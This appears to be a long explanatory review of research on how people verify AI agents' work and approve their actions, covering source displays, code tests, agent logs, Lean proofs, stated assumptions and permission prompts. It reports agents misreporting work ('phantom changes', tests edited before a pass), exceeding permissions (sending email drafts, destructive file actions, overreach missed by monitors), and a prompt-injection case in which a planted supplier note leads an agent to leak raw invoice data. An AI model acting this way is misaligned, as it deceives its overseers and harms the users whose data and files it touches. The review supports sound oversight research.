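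Sometimes there is no evidence to show. One task asked for the closest wheelchair-accessible bar to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia. The agent's reasoning included "Answering using domain knowledge", and the answer didn't come from any page it had visited. The answer could still be right, but a reader who sees an empty evidence list can tell that wheelchair access may not have been looked up, and can phone the bar to find out. The list could also be empty because the model missed a page, but the reader would still have nothing to check the answer against.

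### Faster checks, but not clearly better ones

To test HANSEL, fourteen people from a research university checked an agent's answers to eight tasks, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and a standard chat display with source links for the other half. Both displays included the action log. People had five minutes per task and could search the web. They had to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to find the right answer themselves.

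| | Chat display with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| When the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| When the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time when the person was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time. With the chat display, people often redid the task in their own browser, sometimes copying the agent's steps one by one. They never had to leave the interface in 23 of the 46 tasks they got right with HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 with the chat display. They also found the work easier with HANSEL. At $30 an hour, the 37 seconds saved are worth about 31 cents, so the saving matters mostly to people who check many outputs.

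The rise in accuracy comes from only four more correct answers out of 56 and wasn't statistically significant (p = .29). Confidence rose significantly, even though people using HANSEL still failed to correct 9 of the 28 wrong answers. Some of the extra confidence may be justified, since seeing a price on the page is a better reason to believe it than seeing a link. The average confidence scores include both right and wrong submissions, so they don't show whether people also became surer of their mistakes. But some participants mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were correct. A researcher was present throughout, so people may have checked more carefully than they would at home.

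### What a passed test covers

When an agent writes code, a person can run the program and see what it does. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Testing is especially useful for people who can't read code, but a passed test doesn't show whether the program works in cases the test leaves out.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied whether people allow for this. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six programs were right, two had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent fault that the checks didn't catch. The researchers told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the program met every requirement.

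With this mix of programs, passing the checks was weak evidence that a program was right. It raised the chance from one in three to one in two, because the programs with silent faults passed too. Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few participants relied on the supplied checks alone. Most did something more, but it often couldn't have exposed the fault.

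| How far the person got with a silent fault | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Did only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
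| Fixed it by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. The supplied example might not, and nor might a test with a cancelled charge. Nine of twelve people fixed this fault. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping class times, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes. Only one person in twelve fixed that fault, although the group's average confidence was 4.08 out of 5.

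These tests are easy to understand once someone has thought of them. A person who has never written a program can tell that a $50 charge and a $50 refund should leave nothing to pay. An agent could show a non-programmer a few such cases with their results, along with the requirements that no test covers. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements and helping people build relevant tests, but they haven't tried either.

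After three tasks, participants saw which of their programs had really worked. In the second half, they fixed 51.4% of the silent faults, up from 27.8% in the first. They were no more likely to go beyond the supplied checks (about 91% did in both halves), but more of their checks were relevant, and they recognised faults more often. Some of this improvement could come from practice. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the fault. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they had and 3.49 when they hadn't.

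### What an agent's log can tell a code reviewer

A test is stronger evidence if someone other than the agent wrote it. An agent that treats a refund as a cancellation may make the same mistake in both the program and the test, and the program will then pass. A test that the project's developers wrote earlier doesn't depend on how the agent interpreted the task.

In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) examined what someone who has to approve an agent's code could learn from the agent's log. The reviewer usually sees only the changed lines and the agent's description of them. They took seven reviewers' questions from an earlier study and added four that matter more when an agent wrote the code. They then rated whether each one can be answered from a log directly, partly or not at all. The table covers seven of the eleven questions.

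| Reviewer's question | Does the log answer it? | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent, model and instructions produced this? | Directly | All three |
| Is there evidence that it works? | Partly | Which tests ran after the last edit, who wrote them and whether they passed |
| Was the change needed? | Partly | Whether the agent saw something fail before it began editing |
| Could it break anything else? | Partly | Whether the agent looked for other code that uses the edited part |
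| Would another solution be better? | Partly | Edits that the agent tried and undid |
| Does the description match the code? | Partly | Actions to compare with the agent's claims |
| Who has the expertise to judge this? | Not at all | Nothing |

A log is only partly direct evidence, because the reviewer still has to interpret it. For example, the log may show that all the tests passed after the final edit, but the reviewer has to work out whether any of them used the new code. The log can also show whether the agent changed a test between a failed run and a successful one. The agent can have good reasons for changing a test, but a reviewer who sees only the final pass wouldn't know to ask about it.

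A person can also catch work the agent claimed but didn't do by comparing its description of a change with the code. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 code changes by agents, in which the most common mismatch was a "phantom change", where the description claimed work that wasn't in the code.

Since few people will read a full log, Estes and colleagues propose a short list of facts from it, each with a pointer to the step it came from. Software would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text, and the list would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation rather than an observed fact. The software might not be able to tell whether a conclusion follows from the step. Nobody has yet tested the list with reviewers, but the researchers plan to measure how often people who use it approve incorrect changes.

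### Proofs that a computer checks

The strongest evidence of this kind is a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that a computer normally does it. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI writes a statement and a proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows.

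Once a proof assistant's kernel has accepted a proof, readers don't need to follow the proof, trust the AI model that wrote it, or know whether the model's reasoning trace was faithful. In the earlier model of checking, the chance of catching a logical error is close to 100%, and the computer does nearly all the work. However, the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

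On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The company published Lean versions of many of the proofs, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45% of the papers have Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code.

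Lean code released with a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result from the same paper.

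Small slips can also change what a formal statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone trying to prove the statement would discover the slip, because Lean would reject any proof of it.

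A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a textbook theorem which implies that a continuous curve over a closed interval has a highest point. In the correct version, there is a point that is at least as high as every other point. Swapping the order of "there is" and "every" turns this into the statement that for every point there is one at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, and a reader who didn't examine the statement would think the computer had verified the textbook theorem.

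Checking a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the statement. Xena hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most intricate groups, and considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because most mistakes in the definitions would probably make the list wrong, and the statement would then be false and impossible to prove.

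Even when the formal statement is right, the proof that Lean checked may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the theorem, because the Lean proof establishes it. But anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because written mathematics contains ambiguities that no general procedure can resolve.

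Translation can even hide the mistakes a reader wants to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that Lean couldn't process, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match, and the system corrected it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A person who uses an AI to translate another AI's argument faces the same risk.

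The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends extra precautions for proofs that might be deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. Tick marks in the editor show that Lean's proof-checking kernel has accepted a theorem, but they can appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof is unfinished. A separate command exposes such gaps by listing everything the theorem assumes. For the strictest check, a person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool then runs the AI's code in isolation, checks the proof again and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The person can still make a mistake in the statement, and the kernel can have bugs, as Lean's did earlier in 2026.

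Running the check can also require more computing power than most people have. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author tried to verify the 13 million lines of code and quickly ran out of memory. The check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. Most people will therefore have to trust someone else's report that the code passed.

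In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority, and says that knowing they are true requires studying them personally. That standard is reasonable for understanding a theorem but stricter than people need for relying on one. Lean is also a program that others can run and test, which makes it a better basis for trust than an assurance generated by the model that wrote the proof.

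Few everyday outputs come with a formal statement that a computer could prove. Even with a Lean proof that $285 minus $200 is $85, the parent wouldn't know whether those were the right prices for the family.

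## Should an agent show the choices it made without asking?

An agent should show the few choices that could change its answer and that the person might have made differently. In one experiment, people relied less on a single result when they could see what other reasonable choices would have produced, but reviewing the results took over two minutes longer. If the agent listed every choice, people would have to do much of the work they wanted to avoid.

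### Answers that are right for somebody else

The parent's aquarium question is underspecified, meaning it leaves open choices that affect the answer. The parent didn't say whether the family lives in Washington state or whether they will visit at weekends, and the agent has to settle both to give a single figure. Suppose annual passes cost $300 and day tickets for four visits cost the amounts below (all figures are invented).

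| | Weekend visits | Weekday visits |
|---|---|---|
| Family lives outside the state | $385 (passes save $85) | $345 (passes save $45) |
| Family lives in the state | $320 (passes save $20) | $280 (passes cost $20 more) |

Each of the four answers is correct for some family. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer "task-valid" if it meets the request as stated and "user-valid" if it also suits the person who asked. In the paper's example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults, confirms the price on the website and tells the agent to buy them. The agent has assumed that all the children live in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door. Checking the website didn't reveal this assumption because the price was real.

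People often leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out. For example, a parent in Seattle may not think to mention living there. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and final versions of 203 questions that three junior researchers had reworded after an unsatisfactory answer from a research agent. The final version added information in 176 cases. In 45% of these, the first version lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population; in 37%, it lacked a technical term; and in 33%, it lacked a preference about the answer.

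Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test questions and gave both versions to three research agents. On one test, the best agent's score for meeting the original question's requirements fell from 0.84 to 0.33 when all the details were missing, but the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood from their lungs. A reader who checked its citations wouldn't have learned from them that it addressed a different problem.

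When all the details were missing, the agents asked for clarification in at most 18% of runs and showed no sign of noticing the gap in 48% to 93%, depending on the agent and the test. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated. If a travel plan assumes a car without saying so, someone who relies on public transport could book a room before finding out.

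### Seeing the results of other choices

Path maps are displays that show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The person sees them after the agent finishes, so the agent can work without interruptions. To find out how to design them, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues screened 2,402 papers and studied 56 that described tools for showing people several options. They identified eight things a designer has to decide:

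- what the display is for;
- how the choices depend on one another;
- whether the person or the agent produces and selects the alternatives;
- when this happens;
- how many alternatives to show at first;
- what explanation to add;
- how to draw the alternatives;
- what the reader can do with them, such as filter or edit them.

These decisions affect each other. If an early choice limits later ones, for instance, a tree shows this better than a plain list.

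Their experiment tested how many alternatives to show. The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on choices that experts considered defensible. The results ranged from positive to negative.

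For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, the median and the highest) or all nine, in a grid that showed which choices led to which result. They gave their own estimate before and after. The main measure was

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate).

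Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.6. For people who saw several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight using the result the person had moved towards.

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance of final estimate from the median result, in standard deviations | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
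| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 |
| Difficulty of the material (nine-point scale) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Difficulty caused by the presentation (nine-point scale) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Useful mental effort (nine-point scale) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

People rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model to change. One participant wanted to try other approaches but wasn't sure "what exactly those would entail". A log of every choice is therefore unlikely to be enough, because readers also need to know what else the agent could have done.

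The experiment probably overstates the benefit for ordinary use. The single analysis always had the most extreme result, whereas an agent's usual answer might be closer to the middle. There was also no correct answer, so a final estimate near the median isn't necessarily more accurate. Although the analyses disagreed about the direction of the effect, people who saw several of them hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible. Showing nine analyses rather than three made no clear difference, so three may be a sensible starting number.

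### Showing decisions while the agent works

If people see a choice early enough, they can correct it before the agent builds on it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about what they do while an agent runs. A run can take from 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten said they often watched for mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the reasoning trace hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media.

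The researchers built SIDECAR, a chat that sits next to the agent's own chat in the browser. It collects the conversation, the reasoning trace, and the code or video frames as they appear. A small, fast model then looks for decisions that the user's request didn't specify and lists each in one line. For example, when someone asks for a web page to organise a shared meal, SIDECAR might list the formula that the agent chose for the number of dishes per guest. Clicking the line shows the code behind it. SIDECAR also suggests ideas to explore, such as tracking allergies. It can draft a follow-up request but can't change the agent's work.

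Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with SIDECAR and one without. Half made short videos and half built simple web tools.

| | Without SIDECAR | With SIDECAR |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median, out of 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt they made progress while waiting (median, out of 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

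SIDECAR listed 54 decisions and 58 ideas, and participants opened 40% of them. While the agent was still working, six participants found a decision they didn't want. Others realised what they had left out of their requests. One said the list revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about".

The study didn't measure whether the finished videos and web tools were better. SIDECAR also depends on a model to identify which decisions matter, and the model may miss some. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent didn't mention and point to the evidence.

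### Showing what the agent ruled out

Long research runs involve many more choices. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 struggled to work out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

Every participant said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and useful, and less when they couldn't. One said they followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out options with reasons. The recommendations may have been good, or the reasons may have been persuasive, so more delegation is an improvement only if people also notice the bad decisions.

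Atlas displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, with its reasons. To test it, Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers each review two runs on questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and contained about 22 postponed options and 6 rejected ones.

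The chat window contained the same information, but people found it much harder to identify the agent's decisions there. Their median rating for how well they could understand them was 3.8 out of 7 with the chat window and 6.0 with Atlas. Eight people used the unexplored branches as a list of things to try next. In a later week of free use, one person read a chat summary that suggested an experiment had worked, then saw from the tree that the agent had never got the intended data.

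The comparison didn't test whether people judged the research more accurately. A clear tree could give them misplaced confidence, as the green ticks seem to have done in the earlier study of web tasks.

### Ask first, list assumptions or compare answers

When a request leaves a choice open, an agent can ask about it, pick an option and say so, or answer for several options. In an example from Song and colleagues, a parent wants to limit a child's use of a tablet. Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices.

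Asking first can prevent mistakes, but agents are poor at knowing when to ask. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that sets up engineering design problems. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about tasks that were already fully specified. Limiting it to questions about items it had marked as assumed stopped the needless questions, but three correct results were lost because the agent didn't ask about some marked items.

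Listing assumptions avoids interruptions, but readers have to notice any wrong ones and work out what they change. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' earlier tests, an interface with a checklist and a list of assumptions didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that in three of four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents probably state them when a request is especially unclear, and the scoring gave no credit for warning the reader.

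An assumption is more useful if the agent also states its effect, as in "I assumed you live outside Washington. If you live in the state, passes save $20, not $85." To write this, the agent has to calculate the answer both ways. If the answer barely changes, the agent can say so, and the parent can ignore the assumption.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. In the invented prices, passes still save money if only the residency or only the day changes, but they cost more than day tickets if both change. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. An agent would have to select a few, and could leave out one that changes the conclusion.

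In data analysis, the agent often has to choose between methods, and the user may not know which is right. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts with different models and assigned perspectives reached different but defensible conclusions from identical data. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes reporting an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value indicates that the result depends on unusual choices. If the four aquarium combinations were equally likely, the m-value for a saving of $85 would be one in four. But the parent knows where the family lives, so they need the answer for their own case rather than the spread across all four.

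### Which choices to show

A choice is worth showing if it changes the output a lot, if the user may well disagree with it, or if it is hard to undo. The agent should weigh these factors together. For example, its choice of search engine probably makes no difference to the saving, so it need not mention that choice, even if the parent would have used another one.

Reading one line about an assumption takes perhaps ten seconds, or about 8 cents of the parent's time. Under the earlier model of checking, if a wrong assumption would cost the parent $20, the line is worth reading when it has more than about a 0.4% chance of preventing that loss. Fifty such lines would cost about $4 to read, and the important one would be harder to notice.

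How hard a choice is to undo matters most for deciding whether to ask before starting. If the person will notice a wrong assumption afterwards, asking first is cheaper when

cost of a question < cost of reading the note + (chance of disagreement × cost of putting it right).

Suppose a question interrupts the parent for two minutes, which costs $1, and there is a 20% chance that they disagree with the assumption. If the agent is only comparing prices, correcting the assumption might take five minutes, or $2.50. The expected cost of carrying on with a note is then about 58 cents, less than the cost of asking, so the agent should carry on. If it is buying non-refundable passes that could waste $20, the expected cost rises to about $4.08, and it should ask. This is separate from getting the parent's consent to the payment itself.

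Limits on what an agent may do are also worth settling early. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when these limits were unclear. It recommends that users state which data an agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, but it hasn't tested this advice.

### Does this hand the work back?

People delegate to save effort, and Dissanayake and colleagues warn that "exhaustive review would forfeit the point of delegation". The extra 138 seconds in the path-map experiment are a modest burden, worth about $1.15 at the parent's rate. With $100 at stake, spending that time is worthwhile if the display has more than about a 1% chance of preventing the loss. Running the alternatives also uses computing power, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't measure.

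SIDECAR doubled the median rating for mental demand, but Atlas reduced people's workload from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. This may be because everyone in the Atlas study had to review the agent's decisions, and Atlas's tree made them easier to find. People without SIDECAR never had to think about the agent's decisions. Showing choices therefore seems to save effort when people would have looked for them anyway, and otherwise to add work.

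Some of that extra work is wasted if the display covers choices the person is happy to leave to the agent. A designer in the SIDECAR study saw real gaps in an algorithm but didn't want to think about algorithms. She wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font. Pu and colleagues suggest letting people set rules for which kinds of decision they see, but they haven't tested this.

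## What should a person see before approving an agent's action?

Before approving an action, a person should see what it will do, whom it will affect and whether it can be undone, next to any limits they set for the task. In one experiment, people with a screen like this approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% for people with an ordinary approval prompt. Most of the difference came from giving people more facts rather than from how the screen arranged them. Even a well-designed screen is of little help to people who have stopped reading the requests.

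### Deciding before anything has happened

The parent can wait until the evening to check the agent's $85 figure. But when the agent asks to buy the passes, it stops and waits for an answer, so the parent feels pressure to reply within seconds, and saying yes spends the money. There is no result to inspect yet, but a mistake caught at this point does no harm.

Products ask for approval in three main ways. Before the agent starts, a plan lists the steps it intends to take. A permission request covers one action, such as running a command or sending a message. A preview shows the result before it takes effect, such as a finished email or a changed file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls one kind of preview a dry run, in which the agent simulates a plan and shows the changes it would make.

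### Approving a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether working on a plan helps people judge it. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent's first plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

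Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted a judgment as well placed if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a lower-rated one.

| | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-placed trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average plan quality (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
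| Tasks carried out correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Someone who trusted every plan would also have scored about 50%, and most people seem to have done roughly that. Participants correctly judged whether to trust the plan in 75% to 97% of cases when the first plan was correct, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

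Editing helped with one flawed plan, which combined two currency trades into one step, so the agent made only one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got both trades, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing made all three correct plans worse on average. Checking each action helped most with a trip to Japan, for which the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit that plan, checking raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence.

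The study used GPT-3.5, an old model, and participants had to learn a rigid format for plans. Current agents' plans may need fewer corrections and be easier to correct. People will probably still trust plans that look tidy but are flawed, since sensible-looking steps also persuaded people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests.

### Approving one action after another

Coding agents can ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

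An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. During a coding study, a research company replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic used the results to argue for its own product. Still, a permission request offers almost no protection if only 5% of people refuse a dangerous command.

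*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People outside software have similar trouble. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the extra ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. Some of the extra approvals may have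 been reasonable, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. They approved 32% of the other six extra actions.

Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about the extra actions, they approved 67% of them. Yan can't explain why this rate was higher, because people saw requests only where their own rules called for them. Both groups reported feeling in control.

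### Asking less often

Anthropic's main response was to ask people for approval less often. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user wanted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps.

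The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. It often identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

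Automated review can also leave people unsure which decisions are theirs. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most either asked for permission constantly or relied on automated review that users could barely see or control. With email set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot once created a draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely.

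A third option is to ask for confirmation at well-chosen points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model in *When Should Users Check?* that schedules these requests to minimise total time. It balances the time each check takes against the work a person would have to redo if an early error went unnoticed. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. This works when someone can fix a mistake by redoing the work, but an irreversible action needs a check just before it happens, whatever the schedule.

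### The same facts in two arrangements

An action can seem harmless on its own but break a rule because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

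The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

- an ordinary prompt, with a short description of the action;
- a detailed prompt, which added the exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient;
- a log, which added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order;
- a "ledger", which contained the same facts as the log but put the user's limits at the top, linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

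The ledger's statement for the invoices began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and added that the agent would send that file to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's rule. Each participant made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
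| Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Error in stated confidence | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The d′ values are calculated from the approval rates. The last row is the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

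As people got more facts, they became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but also somewhat less willing to approve anything. Comparing the log with the ledger isolates the effect of organisation, but the result is inconclusive. After adjusting for differences such as task type, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the effort was about the same.

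People who read the ledger still approved 7 of 40 requests whose problem was visible in the action itself, and 22 of 80 whose problem depended on earlier steps. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain a file that has passed through several others. They haven't tested whether people would notice a wrong statement.

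Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. Suppose only 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would wrongly reject about 58 more legitimate ones. Based on the median times, they would also spend almost five more hours deciding, worth about $140 at the parent's $30 an hour. A screen like this makes sense for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but not for every click.

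### Showing the effect

Many approval requests show only a command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave them too little information (some reports fall into both groups). One request showed a long line of code that only changed the word "hello" to "replaced" in a single file. A short command can be just as hard to understand, since "python3 setup.py" runs whatever setup.py contains. Where the reports showed whether the damage could be undone, 40% of it was permanent.

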